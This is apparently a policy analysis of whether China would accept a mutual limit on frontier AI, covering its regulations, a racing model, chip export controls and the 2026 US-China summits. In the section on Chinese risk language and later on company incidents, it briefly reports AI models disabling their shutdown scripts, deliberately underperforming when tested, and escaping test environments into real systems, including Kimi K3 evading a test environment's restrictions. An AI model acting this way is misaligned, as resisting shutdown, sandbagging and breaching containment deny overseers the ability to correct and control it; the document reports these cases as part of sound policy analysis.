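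China would want its own inspectors in the data centers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are trying to protect their models from Chinese spies. To reconcile these aims, the draft treaty would require supervision of the inspectors' access to data and forbid them to take any away. It would also allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. Each exception would make the treaty easier to sign but leave the other side less sure that nothing was hidden.

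The US government would need new legal powers too. If it took private chips to consolidate them, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. Its support for an agreement is also in doubt. According to VOA, President Trump said at the November summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The United States has also left arms control treaties, including the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, which it accused Russia of violating. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether an agreement would outlast the president who signed it, particularly if it required China to open its chip factories in the first few months.

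## Would reducing existential risk serve the Chinese government's interests?

Human extinction would end the Chinese Communist Party's rule, so its leaders have as much reason to prevent it as anyone else. They may still refuse limits on frontier AI if they think the danger is remote, or if the limits would require them to give up too much of what they want from the technology.

### What the government wants from AI

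Chinese officials present AI above all as a source of economic growth. In March 2026 the national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that the plan binds government bodies throughout the country. Local governments must plan how to carry it out, and central funds go first to its priorities. One of these is "AI Plus", a programme to use AI across the economy and in government. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reports that in October the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, followed up with 19 measures on science and industry that promote AI in manufacturing and consumer products.

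This aim conflicts less with a limit on frontier training than with a limit on the number of chips. A factory that uses AI to inspect parts can gain a lot from existing models, and even the strict draft treaty from Berkeley would let companies keep running those. But serving hundreds of millions of users takes a great many chips, even if nobody trains a larger model.

The Party's desire to keep political control gives it a reason to fear AI that does not follow instructions, but also a reason to keep foreigners away from Chinese AI. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, gives the example of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion. The Chinese authorities barred the founders from leaving the country and in April 2026 ordered the companies to call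 off the deal. A government that goes this far to stop an American company from buying one start-up will not easily agree to show foreign inspectors the training code of China's best developers.

Technological self-reliance means making the chips and software at home. In 2026 the website of Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a group of essays about what people need as AI grows stronger. In an unusually frank one, Yang Jianlei admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and is better at improving existing technology than at inventing new kinds. The government pays companies to reduce this dependence. Sun reports that a development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it does not, while Hangzhou offers 30 and 20 percent. A cap on the size of training runs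 would not interfere with the pursuit of self-reliance, but a treaty that froze chip technology, as the Berkeley draft would, is incompatible with it.

China's military aim gives it reasons both to oppose and to support limits on AI. In his report to the 2022 Party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, which is a reason to oppose any limit that covers the army. But Chinese officials also fear American AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China could respond by building an equally good model or by seeking an agreement that restrains both countries. The same month, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations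 urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid an arms race.

Lastly, the government wants to help write the world's rules for AI and to speak for poorer countries. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that the United Nations should play the main role and that no country or company could solve the problem alone (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). These aims give the government a reason to support an agreement that it helps to write, and a reason to oppose a limit that would lock in the present gap. Chinese officials would find such a limit hard to defend to the countries they claim to represent. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an article on the obstacles to governing AI globally,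 cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital.

On balance, these aims are compatible with a limit on the most extreme systems, as long as Chinese companies can still use AI widely and keep improving their chips. A halt with foreign inspectors would fit these aims much less well.

### How official language about catastrophe has changed

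In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions an expert gives a lecture and Xi then makes a speech, which state media summarise. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Most of the speech covered other topics, including chips, basic research, education and finance.

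Specialists noticed the paragraph on risk because such summaries usually give safety only a sentence or two. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that China's leaders had never before called AI risks unprecedented. ChinaTalk found the proposals much more specific than earlier ones. But Xi did not name a particular danger. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the leaders had discussed risks from the most advanced systems. Most Chinese AI regulations in force at the time dealt with political content, privacy and bias.

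Chinese standards experts have been far more explicit. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In the first version, the committee wrote that it could not rule out future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. In the second, it added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it adopted preventing loss of control as a principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

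In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) took the second version as a sign that Chinese technical experts and policy advisers were increasingly concerned about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They also noted that the Party's focus on controlling information had not weakened.

By the third version, published in September 2026, some of these dangers had moved from the future into the present. In the TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves, and that people should watch whether this will outrun human control. It describes reported cases in which models:

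- disabled the script that was supposed to shut them down
- performed worse on purpose when they noticed that someone was testing them
- broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores

American AI safety researchers worry about the same behaviour. The committee also wants experts to work out shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and asks for prompt action against dangers to human survival. But in the same opening passage it calls the development of AI the "first priority", and it proposes no slowdown.

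Xi had already used similar language in July 2026, when he told an audience in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In November, the journal Qiushi went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that AI might develop goals of its own during an "intelligence explosion", which could threaten human survival. It added that such risks cross borders quickly and that no country can contain them alone.

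jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, a China researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It is still a journal article. Some readers take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and like TC260's framework it contains no call to slow down. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, such as a burst of intelligence. In June the same website had carried Yang's essay, in which he dismissed the fear that machines will replace people as a product of ignorance and described AI as a tool of production without a will of its own. So the Party does not yet seem to have a single line on the subject, or at least does not enforce one.

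### What Chinese companies actually have to do

Much of what the Chinese government has published on AI risk places no legal duty on companies, and its strongest rules are mostly about content.

| Measure | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of generative AI services (2023) | Binding on services for the Chinese public | Content, training data |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Binding, but general on AI | Security, support for the industry |
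| 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026) | Binding on government bodies | Growth and wide use |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Official duties in general terms | Includes loss of control |
| Safety framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Voluntary guidance | Includes loss of control |
| Party and State Council guidelines (October 2026) | Direction to government agencies | Wide use, risk monitoring |
| Safety standard for AI agents | Mandatory once finished, now in draft | Agent safety |

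Registration is the strictest of these. A company cannot legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without it, and Sun counts 748 services that had registered by the end of 2025. The application includes a report of more than 100 pages in which the company documents where its training data came from, describes its tests of the model for 31 kinds of risk, and explains what it will do if the model produces forbidden output. The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. None of these groups covers deceiving developers or resisting being switched off, so a model that might do either could pass.

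Registration also comes too late to address existential risk, because it applies only when a company offers a service to the public. A developer can train a model and use it internally, for example to write the code for its successor, without registering anything. China has no training-compute threshold like those in the EU and California. In its framework, TC260 instead grades risks by factors such as how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

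Still, registration shows that the government can make the whole industry wait. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* points out that Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished its rules. Officials were worried about what the chatbots might say, but they could use the same power against a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. They would need new test questions more than new institutions.

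The revised Cybersecurity Law is the first Chinese statute of this kind to include AI. A single sentence in its article on AI commits the state to supporting research, building computing infrastructure, monitoring risks and promoting use. Companies that skip registration now face fines or suspension, but the law contains no separate duty to prevent loss of control.

The rules for AI agents come closest to such a duty. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two economic ministries told developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and wanted users to have the final say over an agent's decisions. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA would be the first in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator,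 called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

Under these rules, an agent that deletes a company's files by mistake has also escaped control, and there is a commercial reason to prevent that. How much the standard reduces existential risk will depend on whether it covers agents that developers use internally and whether a failed test can stop a model's development.

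### Is China racing to build superintelligence?

Many American arguments about AI assume that China is racing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Several China specialists disagree. After the Politburo session, the researcher Kristy Loke wrote for DigiChina that China's leaders think they can win the competition with the United States by putting AI to use, and that they are not trying to reach AGI first. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that the published version of Xi's speech did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. Zheng Nanning, the expert who lectured the Politburo, specialized in computer vision in an earlier period of AI research.

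The government's spending fits this reading, because it spreads its support widely. If it wanted to be first to superintelligence, it would probably gather the country's best chips in one laboratory, as Harithas suggested. Sun reports that Shenzhen's first round of vouchers for training compute, worth nearly 200 million yuan, went to about 40 companies. Each received an average of about 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), far too little to train a frontier model. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, examined company charters, contracts and policy documents and found that the state usually owns only a minority of an AI company. It influences strategy through board seats and special shares, but the founders usually run the business. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents do not reveal every channel of influence, and a secret state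 project would not appear in them.

On this reading, the Party also has a reason to avoid building a superintelligent machine, because it does not tolerate independent centres of power and such a machine would be one. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, an American think tank on relations with China, doubts that this would stop the Party from building AGI. She thinks Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as it is useful to the economy and has basic safety mechanisms. Fear of losing control can equally lead a government to invest in better controls and continue development.

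Some of the evidence that China is not racing is also evidence that it would not sign a treaty. A government that sees AI as a better machine tool has no reason to hurry towards superintelligence or to give anything up to prevent it. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If the Chinese government thinks the same, its relaxed attitude could end quickly once it changes its mind, and it might then race or negotiate.

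A more suspicious reading is that Chinese officials talk about safety because it is useful in diplomacy, and that a country that is behind gains from anything that slows the leader. TC260 published its latest framework in English as well as Chinese, and Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, thinks the translation was clearly aimed at Western readers. The committee lists export controls by "individual countries" among the safety risks, since they could cut off supplies of chips and software. Supply failures are a real problem for a company that depends on them, but calling them a safety risk also makes the framework an argument for selling China more chips.

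The suspicious reading doesn't easily explain China's reaction in September 2026, when American AI leaders asked for a slowdown. A country that only wanted to hold back the United States should have welcomed the idea, but Chinese state media attacked it. *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, the *Global Times* spoke of a "Cold War playbook", and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, according to CNA. A day later the ministry's spokesman called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". The simplest explanation is that Beijing expected American companies to set the terms of any slowdown and use them against China. Amodei had proposed lengthening the American lead first, partly by denying China chips. Beijing's rejection of his plan is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a limit that bound both countries equally.

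Statements by leading Chinese technologists suggest that the industry, at least, does not want to slow AI development. Eric Xu, who currently chairs Huawei, said Chinese developers may have to speed up before they can "also feel the risks" that American companies describe. Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters most. In his view, regulators should restrict only systems that can go beyond the limits of their design or change their own goals (sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*).

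Gao's exception would restrict the systems that people worried about existential risk fear most, and Chinese companies may already be working towards them. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that China is further along with this than many people in the West realise. A model that trains itself does not necessarily choose its own goals, so Gao might see no conflict. But an agreement based on his exception would have to define which systems it restricts, and no known test can reliably show that a model has kept the goals its developers gave it.

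Other Chinese scientists take the danger more seriously. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, joined Western colleagues in Venice in 2024 in signing a statement that called AI safety a global public good. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Xi borrowed that phrase when he described AI as an international public good, although Xi was referring to AI itself rather than AI safety. In June 2026 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang 2026), a report on artificial superintelligence. Its contributors include people from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a state institute for electronics standards. In 2025 Singer considered the Chinese AI safety movement influential and growing, but still a minority among people who work on technology policy.

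Companies have also begun to describe the problem in their own systems. DeepSeek warns in a recent paper, co-written by its founder Liang Wenfeng, that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment. Moonshot did not answer questions about the incident, and few Chinese laboratories publish safety test results.

Chinese officials and their technical advisers appear to believe that people could lose control of AI, since they have written about the risk in more detail each year, and much of that writing is in Chinese and meant for Chinese companies. They also use the subject in diplomacy, as other governments do. But there is no sign that they would make sacrifices for safety. No Chinese authority is known to have stopped a training run or held back a model because the model might escape control. An official decision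 to do so would be much better evidence of a commitment to safety than another framework.

Paul Triolo, writing for DigiChina, thinks China's leadership sees falling behind in AI as an existential threat in its own right, because it believes the United States wants to reach AGI first and use it against China. If he is right, Chinese leaders are weighing the danger of an AI catastrophe against the danger of American power, and the second is more familiar to them.

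### When would a mutual limit be the better choice?

A small model can show what this weighing depends on. Suppose the Chinese government chooses between joining a limit on frontier AI that also binds the United States and staying out, in which case both countries race. The value of the limit is set at zero, and everything else is measured against it. If China stays out, it ends up leading with probability *q*, which is worth 100 to its government. Otherwise it ends up behind, which costs it 50. Racing also adds an expected cost *C*, because it makes a catastrophe more likely than it would be under the limit. The value of staying out is then

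100*q* − 50(1 − *q*) − *C* = 150*q* − 50 − *C*.

The government should prefer the limit whenever this is negative, so whenever *C* is greater than 150*q* − 50.

| Chance of leading (*q*) | Value of racing without catastrophe | The limit is better if *C* is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −20 | anything, even zero |
| 0.33 | 0 | above 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | above 25 |
| 0.8 | 70 | above 70 |

With a 20 percent chance of leading, the government should want the limit even if it dismisses the risk of catastrophe, because it expects to lose the race. With an 80 percent chance, it should want the limit only if it takes the danger very seriously. The numbers 100 and 50 are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. As long as leading is good and falling behind is bad, there is some value of *q* below which the limit is better for purely competitive reasons.

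*C* is the added probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as leading is good, its harm is 1,000, and *C* reaches 70 when racing adds seven percentage points to the risk. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. A Chinese leader who put the risk at 10 percent and thought the limit would halve it would have a *C* of 50 and prefer the limit at any *q* below two thirds. A leader who agreed with Yang Jianlei that AI is just a tool would put *C* near zero and prefer the limit only if *q* were below one third. The Chinese government has not published an estimate, and its warnings about human survival are not enough to tell which leader's view is closer to its own.

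A compute shortage lowers *q*, China's chance of leading. Each drop of ten percentage points in *q* lowers the *C* needed for a limit by 15. American companies have between nine and 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, so *q* should be low today if leading means having the most capable model. But Chinese leaders would decide based on their own estimate of *q* over the whole period the limit would last. If they expect Huawei's production to catch up in the 2030s, they may put *q* at 0.2 over the next three years and 0.5 over the next 15. They would then favor a short limit, which would give their chip industry time to catch up, and be suspicious of a long one.

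If Loke is right that China's leaders hope to win the AI race through wide use of the technology, they may rate their chances well above what the gap in frontier models suggests. Yang names China's plentiful electricity and millions of manufacturers as advantages. A government that thinks this way would give up little by accepting a limit on training, because it could still compete on use.

The same shortage makes the limit less attractive to the United States. Suppose one of the two countries must end up leading, both value the outcomes equally, and they agree about the odds. If China's chance is 0.2, America's is 0.8, and the American government wants a limit only if *C* is above 70. If the two are evenly matched, both want one if *C* is above 25. In this model, an agreement is easiest to reach when neither side expects to win. Overconfidence makes agreement harder, because if each government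 puts its own chance at 0.8, both want a limit only if *C* is above 70.

A limit that froze China in second place, with fewer and weaker chips, would be worth less to Beijing than the zero assumed here. If it were worth −20, joining at *q* = 0.2 would be better for China only if *C* were above zero, and if it were worth −40, *C* would have to exceed 20. The terms of an agreement, such as whether Chinese companies may keep improving their chips, can therefore matter as much as the danger it is supposed to prevent.

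Above all, the model assumes that both sides keep to the limit. Suppose instead that the United States secretly goes on racing with probability *d*, and that China then ends up behind and faces the full added risk of catastrophe as well. Joining is now worth −*d*(50 + *C*), and it beats staying out only if

*d* < (50 + *C* − 150*q*) / (50 + *C*).

With *q* at 0.2 and *C* at zero, China should join only if it thinks the chance of American cheating is below 40 percent. With *q* at 0.8 and *C* at 80, a chance of 8 percent is enough to keep it out. The American government faces the same calculation about China. As the arithmetic of undeclared chips showed, neither could be confident of finding a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e, so either could refuse to sign even if it sincerely wanted the limit.

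The model also represents the Chinese government as a single actor with one set of payoffs. A mayor whose career depends on a new data center would lose from the limit right away and get only a small share of the benefit from lower risk. A security official may care most about what American AI systems can do to Chinese networks. Xi can overrule both, but he gets his information about AI through people like them.

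Smaller commitments avoid most of these problems. Reporting serious accidents or testing agents before release barely changes anyone's chance of leading in AI, so a government can agree to them even if it thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely and does not trust the other side.

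## Do chip restrictions make Chinese cooperation more or less likely?

In 2026 the United States and China discussed the dangers of AI while the American government was keeping the best American chips from Chinese companies. Supporters think the chip restrictions make the Chinese government more willing to bargain, while critics think they convince it that American safety proposals are another way to hold China back.

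### Why restrictions might help

A government that withholds something valuable can later offer it in exchange for something else. For this to work with chips, the Chinese government has to want them, and the United States has to be able to withhold them and willing to provide them once it gets what it asked for.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons why chips are a weaker lever than American policymakers assume. Smugglers get around the controls, developers learn to do more with less compute, and much of the benefit of AI goes to whoever uses it, often with only a small model. These are good reasons to doubt that controls can stop Chinese AI, but chips can still be useful in negotiations if China wants them. Dealers in mainland China were asking three times as much for a server of H200s in October 2026 as a year earlier, so Chinese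 companies clearly want the chips. The Chinese government wants them much less, since it has held up imports to protect its own chipmakers.

Chatham House also complains that American policy keeps changing, which is a stronger argument against bargaining. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and then allowed sales of the H200 with a 25 percent tariff, while Congress pushed for tighter controls. The administration gave up some leverage for money and asked for nothing on safety. After President Trump suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years anyway, Chinese officials had even less reason to make concessions to get them sooner.

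Restrictions could also make China more willing to cooperate by weakening its hope of winning. In the simple model of the choice between racing and a mutual limit, a government that expects to lose should want the limit even if it dismisses the risk of catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made an ambitious version of this argument in late 2024. He proposed that a coalition of democracies block its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools, gain a clear lead, and then offer to share the benefits of AI. He argued that its adversaries would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". But the bargain he described would require them to give up competing with democracies, which is a much larger concession than accepting a limit that binds both sides. The Chinese government could want a mutual limit and still refuse his bargain.

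A third argument is that the United States is more willing to talk when it is ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that he did not think there would be any talks with China about AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve discussions.

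Approving discussions commits a president to little, though, and the same confidence can make him unwilling to accept limits. In September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He put the lead at a year or more, well above most measurements, and gave it as his reason for not sharing technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

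### The containment objection

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, makes the opposite case at length. It traces compute governance back to researchers who worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, including terrorists. Around 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China, and Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, made advanced computing a matter of national security. Compute governance, which had been meant to control a dangerous technology, thus became a way to slow China down.

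Existing export controls affect how the Chinese government would view a chip registry or a training limit. Chinese officials can reasonably suspect that the United States would use a list of China's data centers to improve the controls. Bessent would not have reassured them in May when he said the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world".

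The restrictions can also limit contact between Chinese and foreign researchers. By mid-2025, the United States had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to attend international conferences. When researchers met in Singapore that spring to agree on priorities for AI safety, Chinese academics attended but none of the leading Chinese AI companies did. The essay does not show that the blacklists caused the companies' absence.

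The Cairo Review essay also argues that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will continue to. It quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 he was one of the best-known advocates of winning that race.

Defenders of the controls reply that loosening them carries risks. Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Some defenders also say their critics have no alternative. The essay proposes that Washington first stop doing things that raise the risk of conflict, then set up a regular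 channel with Beijing to discuss the most advanced AI.

In September 2026, Chinese state media attacked Amodei's plan for a slowdown, which included tighter chip controls. This gives some support to the objection that chip restrictions make Chinese cooperation less likely. But in the same month, the Chinese government agreed to talk to the American government about AI risks. It seems to object more to limits that come with chip denial than to the subject of safety.

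Restrictions could also make an agreement harder if they lead China to replace American chips faster. A foreign supplier cannot attach conditions to a chip that Huawei makes, so an agreement would then depend more on Chinese cooperation. The Cairo Review essay reports that even Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, thinks the controls have accelerated China's advances in AI. Trump made a similar argument about the chips themselves in November, saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

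Trump's remark implies that China would make fewer chips if the United States sold it more, which is less plausible now than it was a few years ago. China now turns down many of the H200s it could buy, and Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, which he attributed to their effort to build their own chips. The controls probably sped up this effort, but lifting them now would not end it.

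The essay's most alarming claim is that a government that expects to lose the race may use force instead of signing an agreement. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to AI as capable as people, they might attack the data centers or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. The model of racing and limits leaves out this possibility. Nothing in 2026 suggests that China was close to such a step. Still, the risk that making China despair of winning would lead to war counts heavily against the controls, even if war is unlikely.

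### Retaliation through minerals

China can also restrict supplies of materials that makers of chips, satellites and weapons need. It produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Building mines and refineries elsewhere would take years.

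In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after the Biden administration widened its chip controls. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in April 2025 China also restricted exports of seven rare earth elements, metals used in magnets and electronics. It was responding to Trump's tariffs, not to chip policy, so China would probably have restricted mineral exports even without the chip controls.

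The clearest exchange came in autumn 2025, when the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September and China answered in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and both governments then shelved their new measures. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Trump and Xi Turn Back Clock While China Flexes Its Muscles* judged that China had used its leverage to win notable concessions.

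The Busan truce shows that countries can use export controls to win concessions. China withheld something that American factories needed at once, asked for something specific and could restore supplies once it got what it wanted. The truce also shows that the United States will give up an export restriction, but it did so to get minerals and cannot offer the same concession again in return for limits on AI. If China can keep using rare earths to get relief from chip controls, it has little reason to accept inspections of its data centers in return for that relief.

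The truce has not ended the dispute over minerals. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its export controls on them. Nearly a year later, the White House was still trying to restore shipments to what it called appropriate levels. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told VOA that China had suspended only the measures aimed specifically at the United States. Exporters still need licences, and China still forbids sales to the American military.

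### The summits of 2026

The official AI talks grew out of the trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two governments discussed AI for the first time in this setting during their eighth round of trade consultations in September. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. This arrangement helps because both men meet often and can reach their leaders, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs or chips can easily interrupt the AI talks.

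Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* reported that the visit produced the incident channel and the Super Intelligence Dialogue, a forum for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems smarter than people. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two results but uses "artificial" instead of "super". Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

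In the Chinese account, Xi also said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Neither government defined "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The channel's usefulness in an emergency depends on those details. If, for example, an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing would need to find out quickly whether someone had sent it.

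Plans for the November meeting were modest too. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described three likely topics: how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how soon, and how to involve more countries. Bessent expected the two governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Neither agenda included chips, compute or a limit on training.

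On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US government restricted remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that it was strongly dissatisfied. It said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. Trump had put off tougher chip limits, CNA reported, and told journalists, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there".

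The meeting went ahead on 19 November and was unusually warm in public. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account did not mention chips, but Xi did say that the two sides should manage differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interpreted this as a reference to the new rule.

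Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them. Bessent added that competition over AI would not affect the leaders' unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

China then chose not to retaliate for the moment. On 24 November it extended the pause on its minerals ban for two months, to 27 January 2027. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and China again asked for dialogue.

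The US and Chinese governments had set their second AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed that future talks cover what developers must do before they release a system, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin. It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place.

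### Did the restrictions make a difference?

The events of 2026 refute the strongest form of the containment objection, which is that chip controls make all cooperation impossible. American controls had been in place for almost four years when China agreed to discuss AI risks, and Xi was still talking about AI safety days after a new restriction that would hurt China's largest technology companies.

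The same events give little support to the claim that controls bring China closer to accepting limits. The two governments agreed to no limits on how many chips anyone may own, how large a training run may be or what a developer may build. An incident channel is useful to both sides whether or not China is short of chips, so Chinese officials might have agreed to it just as readily if they could buy any chip Nvidia makes.

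The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the controls. The September agreements came after a year of truce and eight months after the US government had relaxed its rules on the H200. Critics of the controls can argue that the talks began because Washington had eased the pressure, and defenders that they began because China was still behind. The November rule came too late to change the plans for Shenzhen, so the summit's going ahead is little evidence of how the rule will affect later talks.

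Beijing's restraint in November also has an explanation unrelated to AI safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was "Xi's best option" for stopping a spiral of further controls. China would lose that option if it restricted rare earths again and destroyed the truce. On this view, the chip restrictions did make China more accommodating, but it offered friendlier relations and minerals in the hope of getting fewer restrictions. The United States could have asked for something on AI as well, but there is no public sign that it did.

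Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said the scandal had exposed infighting in Washington, which left Chinese officials unsure whom they could talk to. Better evidence should come soon, because Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce and the pause on additional rare earth controls both expire on 10 January. If the AI dialogue continues on schedule while China retaliates over trade, that would suggest the two governments have separated AI safety from the chip dispute. If the dialogue stops whenever the United States tightens its controls, the critics will have a much stronger case.

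### Could the two sides trade chips for limits?

People have sketched several versions of such a trade. In Lennart Heim's version, suppliers would sell chips only to countries that enforce agreed rules on their use. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would approve chip sales among its members by default, but require the chips to go into monitored data centers. The Cairo Review essay suggests that the United States take a smaller first step to build confidence by relaxing its controls on inference hardware, but does not specify what China should do in return.

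Inference chips can help developers train models as well as run them, because the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are inference. These chips look like a safe concession because they are poorly suited to the first stage of training, but they become more useful for training as developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning.

The suppliers have four main things to offer.

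| Offer | Can the suppliers take it back? | Does the Chinese government want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips abroad | Yes, almost at once | Not much, though its companies rely on them |
| H200s and similar chips | No, they can only stop later sales | Not much so far |
| High-bandwidth memory | No, but Huawei needs a steady supply | Probably a lot |
| Chipmaking tools | No, and a machine works for years | Probably most of all |

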